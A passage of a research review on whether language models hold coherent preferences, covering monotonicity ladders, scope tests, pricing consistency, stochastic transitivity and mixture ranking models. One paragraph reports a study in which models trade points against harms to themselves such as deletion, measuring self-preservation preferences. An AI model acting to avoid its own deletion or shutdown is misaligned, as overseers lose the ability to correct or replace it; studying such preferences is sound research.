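| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

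Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score of all. The lowest was 10.1%, for the base model of GLM-4.5.

These results apply to improvements described in words. Ajayi and colleagues left out outcomes that differ only in a quantity, such as sums of money, and models may do better with those. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, giving only each one's expected return and standard deviation. Every model got a perfect score when one portfolio was better on both numbers. Cycles among three portfolios were also rare, with transitivity scores from 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.000 for several others. But adding a clearly worse third portfolio changed how strongly most models preferred one of the original two.

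### What strict monotonicity measures

Sampling noise can make a coherent model fail this test. Suppose the rising curve above gives a model's true chances, with version 4 winning with probability 0.50 and version 5 with probability 0.65. In 20 trials each, version 5 should win three more times on average, but the standard deviation of that difference is √(20 × 0.50 × 0.50 + 20 × 0.65 × 0.35) ≈ 3.1. Version 5 will win fewer times than version 4 in about 13% of experiments. The other five steps can also reverse by chance, so the model would pass at all six steps only about 40% of the time.

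Ajayi and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero. A model that answers immediately should then give nearly the same reply to the same prompt each time. The 20 trials would therefore provide little more information than two, one for each order of the options, and most win rates should be close to 0, 0.5 or 1. Noise could still matter for models that reason before answering, because a small difference early in a long text can change the answer at the end. The researchers describe two checks for whether dips are larger than expected by chance, but report no results from either.

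A model can also pass without responding to the improvements at all. If it always picks the statement, its curve stays at 0, which passes because the rule allows ties. A program that always answered "A" would choose each option exactly half the time at every step and get a perfect score. Its poor accuracy within ladders would reveal the problem, but a model with strong opinions about most pairs would be harder to detect. For Opus 4.6 with reasoning, 80.1% of curves passed but only 58.0% had a significant upward trend, so at least 22% passed without one. Those flat curves may be reasonable, since no amount of happiness for ten minutes has to outweigh a disaster, but they aren't evidence that the model weighs improvements consistently.

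*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) treated flat curves the opposite way. In its game, a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. In most versions, picking 3 also brings a harm to the model, such as deletion or reduced computing power, with an intensity from 0 to 10. The paper classed flat responses as showing no trade-off, and found coherent preferences in only 5 of 48 combinations of model and stake. That is too strict, because the prompt told the model to maximize its points, so a model that always picks 3 may just be following instructions. Another 22 combinations were classed as "unstable", but a small reversal was enough for that label. GPT-4o's response to deletion was "unstable" even though it ranged from always picking 3 to never picking it.

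Ajayi and colleagues' other measures help to show what kind of failure occurred:

- The trend test asks whether wins increase across the seven versions as a whole. It found a significant increase in 77.2% of curves on average. It treats the 20 trials as independent, so it overstates the evidence if most of them are copies.
- Isotonic regression finds the closest curve that never changes direction, and R² measures how well that curve fits. For the failing curve above, the closest such curve replaces 13 and 9 with 11 and 11, and R² is 0.96. The average across models was 0.93, so most failures were dips in an otherwise orderly curve.
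- The held-out test predicts choices from the version number and the identity of the outside statement. It fits a regression to 80% of the pairs and scores it on the rest. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen win gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen loss. It averaged 91.8%, compared with 66.4% after the researchers shuffled the version numbers.

Together, these results show that the models responded to the improvements. They don't establish a single ranking, because a model can generally favor better versions and still follow rules that sometimes override that preference. A model that consistently preferred worse versions would also score high on the isotonic and held-out measures.

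The base model's result is hard to interpret. Its R² was 0.964, and Ajayi and colleagues describe its trend as strong but in the wrong direction, yet their trend test, which detects only increases, was significant in 87.4% of its curves. They also scored the base model from its token probabilities instead of sampled answers. Exact ties are much less likely with probabilities, so the base model could fail because of a tiny dip that would disappear in another model's answers. Post-training may well make preferences more consistent, but the difference between 10.1% and 79.5% probably exaggerates the effect.

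### Reasoning and size

Reasoning raised the share of passing curves in five of the six models, by far the most in the GPT-5.4 family. In the sixth, GLM-4.5 Hybrid, the share fell by almost nine points. The upward trend became less common in all six, which suggests that reasoning also made more curves flat. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), which measured social bias, found that reasoning made models favor one of two options more strongly and vary less when the wording changed. A more decisive model will have more win rates at 0 or 1, where there is less room for a dip, even if its values are no more coherent.

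The held-out test gives a partial check on this. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4 Nano's score on the test by 8.9 points, but some of that improvement came from knowing which statement was the alternative. Subtracting the score with shuffled version numbers leaves a gain of about 2.5 points for Nano and 3.8 for GPT-5.4, and a loss of about one point for Mini. Reasoning may help these models apply their preferences more consistently, but Nano's increase from 25.3% to 58.2% is not a good measure of how much.

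Performance did not consistently improve with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than both the smaller Nano and the larger GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning, which conflicts with Mazeika and colleagues' claim that coherence increases with scale. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, might make the small model more coherent. That is speculative, and a comparison of three models from one family can't separate the effect of size from that of differences in training.

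Larger models do seem more consistent in other ways. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that larger ones gave steadier answers to paraphrased questions. But the questions had correct answers, and knowing the correct answer is one reason to repeat it. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), researchers could estimate what larger models would pay for features of a hotel room, but smaller models' choices depended too heavily on the order of the options for the method to work. *PriceBench* (2026) found that more capable models chose more decisively when making bookings, but were not willing to pay systematically more or less. These findings fit the ladder results if capability mainly reduces noise and sensitivity to order, and does less to make a model apply one ranking to every comparison.

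### Contradictions in the training text

Failures were most common on questions about religion and personal freedom. Without reasoning, an average of 40% of curves about religion and 38% of those about personal freedom passed, compared with 68% of those about life and species. Reasoning widened the gap. GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 56% to 90% on life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion.

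Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing contradictions in their training text, where people disagree deeply about religion and freedom but much less about saving lives. That would favor the imitation account. They also argue that simple noise can't be the cause, because it would affect every subject equally.

The evidence for a pattern across subjects is thin. The audit left one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species, so a single badly worded version could spoil many of the religion curves for every model. Noise also affects subjects unequally, because it causes the most reversals when options are close in value. A statement about saving lives may beat most alternatives so easily that its win rate stays near 1.

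Human disagreement alone also doesn't explain a dip. Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer ten minutes of happiness to saving the alligator, and all 100 agree that intense happiness is better still. If everyone is consistent, those 60 will also prefer intense happiness to saving the alligator, and some of the other 40 may join them, so the share can't fall. A model that copied this population would pass the ladder test, even though copying a population can produce cycles among unrelated options.

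The share could fall if people disagreed about whether the change was an improvement. This is plausible for religion, where one person may welcome a stronger version of an outcome that another dislikes. But the audit kept only ladders whose order GPT-5.5 accepted, and the tested models rarely disputed the order in direct comparisons. The share could also fall if the wording of each version led the model to imitate a different group of writers, but this would be very hard to distinguish from a bundle of rules triggered by words. The most useful next experiment would be to give the same ladders to people, because the imitation account predicts that people's curves will dip in the same places.

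### Improvements with a price

Economists who ask people to value clean water or wildlife have long used a similar check, called a scope test. It tests whether people value a larger improvement at least as much as a smaller one that it includes. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, ran scope tests on six models. Each model advised a household on whether to vote for a water-quality policy at annual taxes from $20 to $3,000. They measured the policy's value as the lowest tax at which fewer than half of the model's votes were yes.

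One policy brought all the water in an area up to at least the second-best of six quality levels, while another brought it up only to the third-best. The first policy includes everything the second does, and the models valued the first less in only one comparison, by an amount that chance could explain. They did worse when the better policy was the one that covered more land. In five of eight comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued cleaning a whole region less than cleaning only the household's local watershed, which lies inside that region. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every comparison that could be scored.

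Alexander and Kling's test handles answers stuck at a ceiling better than a strict monotonicity test does. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round trials at a household income of $75,000, even when the tax was $3,000 a year. They didn't count a comparison as a pass if both policies reached that ceiling. Their results make it less likely that models generally fail to value improvements, at least when the scale is explicit and the model can reason. But they point out that a model could pass by using a rule of thumb, such as recommending a fixed share of income and reducing it with distance. The answers are also advice to a household, so they may not reflect the model's own preferences.

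### Putting a price on someone else's preferences

Ford, Bahk and colleagues, in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, measured how far the amounts of money models state depart from any single utility function. They gave each model a short description of a person, such as someone who mainly wants a cheap flight. In some questions, they asked for the most this person would pay for an item. In others, they presented two priced offers and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

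Suppose a model says that the person would pay at most $400 for flight X, which costs $300, and at most $500 for flight Y, which costs $360. The person would gain $100 from X and $140 from Y, so Y could cost $40 more before they became indifferent between the two. If the model says $15 when asked directly how much more Y could cost, no pair of values for the flights fits all three answers. The best compromise values the flights at about $408 and $492, and misses each answer by about $8.

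Ford and colleagues calculated the same kind of error for 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels, asking each one 15 times. They let each item have any value, so the errors can't come from a poor theory of what makes a flight attractive. The table shows the typical error as a percentage of the listed prices. For 48 pairs of offers, the last two columns show how often the two kinds of question gave amounts that differed by more than chance would explain, and how often the answers clearly favored opposite offers.

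| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Amounts differ | Opposite choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

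One utility function is a useful but inexact approximation for flights and apartments, and a poor one for hotels. Qwen had the largest hotel error, yet its amounts differed least often, probably because its answers varied so much that real differences were harder to confirm. Another test compared a direct answer about two offers with the sum of answers along a chain of offers between them. The two should be equal, but they differed by more than chance would explain in 6.2% to 68.8% of cases, depending on the model.

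Some of the hotel error may come from the method's assumptions that a dollar matters equally to a person at every price and that they have no fixed budget. The hotels ranged from half a star to five stars and from $100 to $1,000 a night, so a person who wants a cheap room might not be able to pay some of the prices.

The amounts describe someone else's preferences, so how well a model estimates them doesn't show whether it has a coherent goal of its own. Ford and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, and what people say they would pay is known to depend on how the question is framed.

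The forum post *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes a similar conflict in questions closer to the models' own preferences. Four models often chose a gamble with a high chance of a small prize, but set a higher selling price for one with a low chance of a large prize. Choices and prices disagreed 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. Psychologists found the same reversal in people in the 1970s.

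## Separating noise from several competing rankings

A model can contradict itself even when every answer comes from a consistent ranking, as in Condorcet's voting paradox. If it picked one of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B at random before each answer, it would choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A.

*Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2010) argues that a cycle in a person's majority choices doesn't show that the person ever had inconsistent preferences. The same caution applies to language models, whose contradictions could come from noise around one ranking, from switching between several rankings, or from rules that apply to particular pairs of options.

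### Conditions on choice probabilities

Let p(A,B) be the probability that a model picks A over B. The first three conditions below apply when p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least ½. The last one applies to any three options.

| Condition | Requirement | What always meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | p(A,C) is at least ½ | One ranking that wins at least half the time in every pair |
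| Moderate stochastic transitivity | p(A,C) is at least the smaller of p(A,B) and p(B,C) | One average score per option, with normally distributed noise |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | p(A,C) is at least the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C) | One score per option, with independent noise that has the same distribution for every option |
| Triangle inequality | p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) is at most 2 | Any mixture of rankings |

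*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains the strong condition by placing the options on a line. If A lies above B and B lies above C, then A and C are the farthest apart, so the choice between them should be the easiest of the three.

The triangle inequality holds for mixtures because a ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so the three probabilities sum to at most 2. Condorcet's example reaches that limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 2. A model can meet this condition and fail the weak condition, or the reverse. For example, if A always beats B, B always beats C, and A beats C half the time, one majority ranking fits, but the sum is 2.5, which breaks the triangle inequality. No mixture produces those answers, because every ranking in it would have to put A above C.

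*Boundedly rational expected utility theory* reports plentiful evidence that people often break the strong condition, but only thin evidence that they break the weak one. People also differ in which model best explains their choices. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, reanalyzed choices between lotteries by 30 people, 18 of whom an earlier index had classified as intransitive. A mixture of rankings best explained the choices of six people, and a single ranking with errors best explained those of eight. Models that allow intransitive preferences fit another seven, and the evidence for the remaining nine was too weak to decide.

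### Testing for a single noisy ranking

Chawla and colleagues tested seven freely downloadable models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each model compared 50 items in pairs in each of four tasks: which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which of two US cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Every pair appeared in both orders and under four wordings, two of which gave the model a role such as professional comedian. The options had random letters as labels.

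The researchers sorted the items by average win rate and examined every set of three in that order. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the strong condition requires A to beat C at least 80% of the time. If A beats C only 65% of the time, the shortfall is 15 percentage points. They averaged these shortfalls for each model and task.

Some shortfall will occur by chance. To estimate how much, they fitted a curve that turned gaps in win rate into choice probabilities, where a larger gap could never mean a lower probability. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the curve. In nearly all cases, the real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones.

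A model with a different ranking for each wording could also produce this result, so the test was repeated within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The excess shortfall persisted, but its size varied widely. The median was about nine percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. Both are statistically significant, but the second is too small to matter much.

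The control for labels is weaker. The published procedure draws two letters for each pair and reuses them for every wording and order. If a model favours certain letters, this will bias some pairs one way and others the other way, and repeating the questions won't cancel the bias. The bias would look like a contradiction that no single ranking can explain, even within one wording and order. Drawing new letters for every question would fix this.

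### How much the rejection covers

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with independent and identically distributed noise can explain the choices. "Identically distributed" means that every option's score fluctuates in the same way and by the same amount. They say Thurstonian models meet the strong condition, which is true when all the variances are equal. But Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own variance, and their version can easily break the condition.

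Suppose A, B and C have mean scores of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 10, 0.1 and 0.1. The probabilities are:

- A over B: Φ(1/√(10² + 0.1²)) ≈ 0.54
- B over C: Φ(1/√(0.1² + 0.1²)) ≈ 1.00
- A over C: Φ(2/√(10² + 0.1²)) ≈ 0.58

The strong condition requires the last probability to be almost 1.00, but it is far lower because A's score fluctuates so much. The average scores still give the single ranking A-B-C. An outcome's score might fluctuate like A's if its value depends heavily on unstated details.

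The moderate condition is a fairer test of this model. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) lists models with normally distributed noise among those that meet it. The example meets the condition because 0.58 is higher than 0.54.

Majority cycles would rule out the unequal-variance model too, because its noise is still independent and symmetric. GPT-OSS 20B's cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman is a problem for both versions, unless it is a sampling accident. Fifty people form 19,600 sets of three, so some cycles will appear by chance where choices are close. The average shortfall also combines true cycles with cases where A beats C a little too rarely. Counting the cycles that reappear in a fresh sample of answers would help.

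Even majority cycles don't rule out every kind of independent noise. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) proves that identically distributed noise can't produce them, and contrasts this with dice that have different distributions. For example, three-sided dice could have the faces 2, 4, 9 (die A), 1, 6, 8 (die B) and 3, 5, 7 (die C). The dice roll independently and each averages 5, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9.

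Each roll of all three dice gives a consistent order, so the dice are also a mixture of rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues cite a general theorem from 1960 that random utility models and mixtures of rankings produce exactly the same pair probabilities if the noise can take any form, including forms where the noise in one option depends on the noise in another. Researchers can therefore use choice counts to separate noise from several rankings only if they first decide what kinds of noise are plausible.

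### The mixture Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model is a random utility model in which item i has a score θᵢ and beats item j with probability e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ). A lead of 2 points gives a probability of about 0.88. Chawla and colleagues extend it to several rankings, which they call components:

p(i,j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · e^θᵢₖ / (e^θᵢₖ + e^θⱼₖ)]

Here πₖ is the probability of using component k for a given answer, and θᵢₖ is item i's score in that component. αₖ is the probability of flipping a coin instead of using the scores. It is meant to account for cases where models decline to choose or report that they are picking at random.

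Condorcet's three rankings fit this formula with πₖ = 1/3 for each. If a tenth of the answers are coin flips and the scores are far apart, each component picks its favored option with probability 0.95. A beats B in two components and loses in one, so p(A,B) is (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.05)/3 = 0.65. By the same calculation, p(B,C) and p(C,A) are also 0.65.

The fit allowed up to five components. Chawla and colleagues summarized how many a model used with an effective number, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), where πₖ is the weight of component k. A component that hardly ever determines an answer adds little to this number. Three equally common components give 3, while weights of 59%, 26% and 15% give about 2.6.

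In tests on artificial answers generated from known mixtures, the recovered scores correlated almost perfectly with the true ones when there was one true ranking. In an example with five rankings, the correlation was still 0.95, and most of the error was in the rarest rankings. The method recovered the rankings poorly when many of them were similar or when most answers were coin flips. Similar rankings are a realistic difficulty for moral questions, because people with different outlooks still agree about many cases.

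These checks show that the method can usually find several rankings when they exist. But all the artificial answers came from the mixture model itself, so we don't know how many rankings the method would find if the answers came from pair-specific rules or from one ranking with unequal noise. A simple way to test the unequal-noise case would be to fit the mixture to the unequal-variance example above, extended to 50 items.

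*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that pair counts contain enough information to identify the components of a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models, except in rare special cases. The result depends on the Bradley–Terry formula being right. Without a specific formula for the noise, many different mixtures can fit the same counts.

To test for overfitting, Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs into five groups, fitted the model to four groups and predicted the fifth. The mixture usually predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking. Its advantage was largest for half-lives and car dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. This was despite the method having found more than one component for five of the seven models on jokes.

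Better prediction is evidence against the simplest single-ranking model, but the comparison left out some stronger alternatives. Chawla and colleagues mention two other explanations for cycles, correlated noise and comparisons along several dimensions. A single-ranking model with a separate variance for each item might also have predicted better than the simplest one.

### Moral rankings in people and models

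The table gives the effective number of rankings in each task. The last column shows how far choices in the car dilemmas fell short of the strong condition, beyond what chance would explain, when the wording and order were fixed. An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge properly.

| Source of answers | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | City populations | Jokes | Excess shortfall in car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
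| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.086 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 4.86 | 3.49* | 0.092 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 3.03 | 1.88 | 0.039 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.086 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.18 | 2.00 | 0.026 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 2.99 | 1.64* | 0.078 |
| Humans | 2.57 | – | – | – | – |

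The human answers came from the Moral Machine survey. The largest component, with a weight of 59%, favors saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. Another, with a weight of 26%, favors saving law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, over children and pregnant women. The remaining 15% belongs to a component that Chawla and colleagues do not interpret.

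Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembles the largest human component, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Imitation could explain this match if training had selected one common human outlook. But a coherent goal of protecting vulnerable people would produce the same ranking, so the match doesn't show which explanation is right. Gemma 3 12B, an earlier and smaller model from the same family, had two main components that resembled neither human pattern. One of them favored saving pregnant women but sacrificing a child in a stroller. The overall rankings of the two models were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06.

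DeepSeek-R1 14B's score of 4.89 is close to the maximum of five, so its answers may come from more than five rankings, or from something that isn't a mixture of rankings. Interpreting the score as five moral outlooks seems unsafe, especially since recovery was less reliable with that many components.

The last column also casts doubt on whether a mixture of rankings explains the contradictions. Gemma 4 31B needed only one component, but its excess shortfall was larger than that of GPT-OSS 20B, which needed almost four. OLMo 3 7B needed one component for half-lives and had the largest excess shortfall of any model listed for that task, about eight percentage points. At least some of the violations must have another cause, possibly the reused labels, unequal noise or rules triggered by particular pairs.

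### Several rankings of facts

Questions about city populations and half-lives have correct answers, so differences in values can't explain why models seem to use several rankings for them. Four of the seven models had an effective number of rankings of about 2 or more for populations, and four did for half-lives. OLMo 3 7B used more rankings for city populations than for deciding whom to sacrifice.

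For populations, Chawla and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to particular cities. Denver was the 19th largest city in the US, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked it third in two components, with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its main component. Among sets of three cities that included Denver, 13.8% broke the strong condition, compared with an average of 5.7%. Qwen 2.5 14B was similarly inconsistent about Louisville. The researchers call these persistent mistakes about specific items structured confusion, rather than noise spread evenly over all items.

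The method can represent confusion about Denver only by adding another ranking of all 50 cities. Similarly, if a model in the moral task treated executives inconsistently but had one view of everyone else, the fit might still produce two or more moral rankings. Chawla and colleagues interpret multiple rankings as different systems of value in the moral task and as confusion in the factual tasks. That is plausible, especially for the human answers, which came from many people. But the method gives the same kind of result in both cases, so interpreting models' answers this way requires separate evidence.

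A single component doesn't show that a model has a good ranking either. For half-lives, Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with partial knowledge produce several rankings, while models with almost no knowledge default to a single uninformative one. A score of 1.00 can therefore come from ignorance as well as from settled values.

### Telling the sources apart

The triangle inequality is the most direct check for rules that depend on the pair. Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A 90% of the time each. These probabilities sum to 2.7, but no mixture of rankings can produce a sum above 2. Rules that respond to different cues in different pairs easily could. Applying this check to Chawla and colleagues' data would show which violations their mixture cannot explain.

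Wasson and colleagues ran a more complete version of this test on choices between violations of seven moral principles. Seven principles have 5,040 possible rankings, and they checked whether any mixture of these rankings could reproduce each model's probabilities. A mixture fitted only 13 of the 60 sets of choices, while a single majority ranking fitted 36. This counts against the idea that models generally draw from several consistent moral rankings, at least when they answer without reasoning. The test may be somewhat too strict, because it used exact probabilities, and a small discrepancy in one pair could make a whole set fail.

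After averaging over all the dilemmas and both orders, Wasson and colleagues found that a mixture fitted four of the five models. Averaging helps explain this result, because the average of several mixtures is always another mixture, so averaging can turn a failure into a pass but never the reverse. Chawla and colleagues fitted their components to answers pooled over four wordings and two orders, so some components may appear only under particular wordings. For example, if a model used one ranking when playing a role and another when not, the pooled answers would require two components even though each wording had only one. Fitting the mixture separately to each wording would test this.

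Passing the mixture test can also be weak evidence of several competing rankings. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) tested 20 models on choices between gambles, using 30 combinations of gamble set and format. On average, a mixture fitted 28.5 of the 30 for base models and 24.9 for models with post-training. A single majority ranking fitted 19.9 for base models and 24.4 for the others. This pattern would be expected if base models imitate many people and post-training selects one character, but the base models may just have been less decisive. Answers that are close to coin flips always fit a mixture, and raising the temperature, which pushes probabilities towards one half, also increased the number of fits.

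A further difficulty is that the same pair counts can come from consistent rankings or from nothing but cycles. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, gives an example in which two people each answer three questions 100 times:

| Answers in one round | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with A-B-C | 33 | 0 |
| Consistent with C-A-B | 33 | 0 |
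| Consistent with B-C-A | 34 | 0 |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 34 |
| **Total choosing A over B** | 66 | 66 |
| **Total choosing B over C** | 67 | 66 |
| **Total choosing C over A** | 67 | 66 |

The first person is consistent in every round and the second in none, but their totals are almost identical, and both sets of totals satisfy the triangle inequality. Birnbaum therefore recommends recording the answers from each round together, and suggests asking each question twice per round to measure errors. If the error rate is e, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so a difference in 32% of rounds implies an error rate of 20%.

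Separate conversations with a language model can't serve as rounds, because the model may use a different ranking in each one. Researchers would have to ask all the questions in one conversation. If the model settles on one character as a conversation continues, as the role-play description suggests, its answers within that conversation should fit a single ranking better than answers from separate conversations. Song and colleagues found the opposite in twelve small and medium-sized models. When the prompt included the model's last ten choices, the average number of combinations that fitted a majority ranking fell from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30. Larger models that reason before answering might do better.

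Other evidence could help distinguish human plurality from confusion and cue-triggered rules. If the model has human plurality, its components should resemble human ones, appear in the base model, and carry over to new situations. For example, a component that protects high-status people from a runaway car should also favor them when medicine is scarce. Inconsistency caused by confusion should be concentrated in a few items and shrink when the prompt supplies the missing facts. If the model follows a cue-triggered rule, removing one detail, such as a person's job, should change the choices that depend on it and leave the rest unchanged.

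Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated their components with independent evidence. They suggest doing so by analyzing the topics in the models' written reasoning or examining activity inside the networks. Some of their models reason before answering, so researchers could group the answers by the main consideration in the reasoning. If answers with reasoning mainly about age follow one ranking and answers with reasoning mainly about obeying the law follow another, the components probably reflect a real difference in how the model chooses. If the reasoning looks the same whichever component fits the answer, the components may be just a convenient summary of the counts.

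## Inconsistencies produced by rules of thumb and by question format

Someone who follows a rule of thumb perfectly can still end up in a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Researchers who guess the rule can predict which options will form the cycle and which changes will break it. They couldn't predict this by assuming a single noisy ranking, so a correct prediction is good evidence for the bundle-of-heuristics account, at least for the choices the prediction covers.

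### A rule with a threshold

Suppose a model has to choose between two rescue plans at a time. Plan A saves 10 people and has a 60% chance of working, plan B saves 12 at 50%, and plan C saves 14 at 40%. The model takes the more certain plan unless the other would save over two more people. B would save only two more than A, so the model takes A over B. C would save only two more than B, so it takes B over C. But C would save four more than A, so it takes C over A. This cycle will reappear however often researchers repeat the questions.

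Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. "Lexicographic" means that the chooser compares options on one attribute first and turns to the next only to break a tie, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. "Semiorder" means that small differences in the first attribute count as ties. Such a rule can be sensible. In Tversky's example, an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable, so when two candidates differ by only a few IQ points, the employer hires the more experienced one.

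The rule predicts where the cycle will occur. A model following it chooses between neighbouring plans by certainty and between the two end plans by the number of people saved, so the opposite cycle, with B over A, C over B and A over C, should never appear. Changing the gap between the plans tests the rule further. If each plan saves g more people than the one before, the rule produces a cycle only when g is at most 2 and 2g is more than 2.

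| People saved by A, B and C | A or B | B or C | A or C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 12 | A | B | A | Ranking A-B-C |
| 10, 12, 14 | A | B | C | Cycle |
| 10, 13, 16 | B | C | C | Ranking C-B-A |

A model that compared the expected number of people saved might also change its ranking as the gap grew, but its preferences would never form a cycle.

Changing the probabilities provides a second test, because the rule depends only on which plan is more certain, not on how much more certain it is. With chances of 90%, 50% and 10%, a model following the rule would still choose C over A, although A would save nine people on average and C only 1.4. A real model would probably stop following the rule before the gap became that large. Finding where it stops would show how much of its behavior the rule explains.

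### Forecasting cycles in people

Tversky tested the idea with five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each step added 1/24 to the chance of winning and cut the prize by 25 cents. Cards showed the chance as the black part of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were adjacent and the better odds when they were far apart. Eight of 18 students did this in a preliminary session, and those eight then chose between every pair 20 times over five weeks.

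One student chose the first gamble over the second 75% of the time, the second over the third 85%, the third over the fourth 80%, and the fourth over the fifth 85%, but chose the first over the fifth only 15% of the time. Six of the eight students had cycles in their majority choices, all in the predicted direction. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive.

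Another 36 students chose from three sets of gambles. With the original set, 13 showed the cyclical pattern. Doubling the steps in probability reduced this to 6, as the rule predicts, because people could now see the difference between neighbouring gambles. Cutting the steps in the prize from 25 cents to 10 reduced it to 8. The strict rule doesn't predict that, since someone who ignores a small difference in odds should take the larger prize even if it is only slightly larger. But with so few people, a fall from 13 to 8 could easily be chance.

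Later psychologists doubted that the students' preferences were really intransitive. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, trace the controversy to Tversky's statistics, which did not allow each participant to have a different true order of preference. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reconsidered the data and concluded that there was no unambiguous evidence of intransitivity. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices fit any lexicographic semiorder.

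If the rule is rare in people, finding it in a language model would be more informative, because the model could hardly have picked it up by copying ordinary choices. It might still have learned the rule from textbooks that describe Tversky's gambles, so researchers should use new stories and numbers. Models are also well suited to the method because a researcher can try hundreds of gaps in separate conversations. If the model uses a threshold, its choices should switch suddenly at about the same gap each time.

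### Order, labels and wording

Some rules depend on a question's format and not on the outcomes it describes. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, show how easily such a rule can be mistaken for a moral value. They repeated an earlier study of Moral Machine dilemmas with the small model LLaMa2-7B, and again it seemed to prefer saving men and old people. But the earlier study's software had distributed the options unevenly between the two labels. Saving men was "Case 1" in 6,249 dilemmas and "Case 2" in only 2,126, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to value men over women. When Oh and Demberg relabelled the options "(A)" and "(B)", the model nearly always picked "(B)", and almost every apparent preference reversed.

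They then balanced the options and gave four open models each dilemma under 16 prompts that varied the labels, order, punctuation or phrasing. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer to all 16 in only 12.6% of dilemmas. This sounds worse than it is, because even if each answer had a 10% chance of departing from the usual one, all 16 would agree only about 19% of the time. The researchers also sampled answers at random and didn't report how often they changed when the prompt stayed the same.

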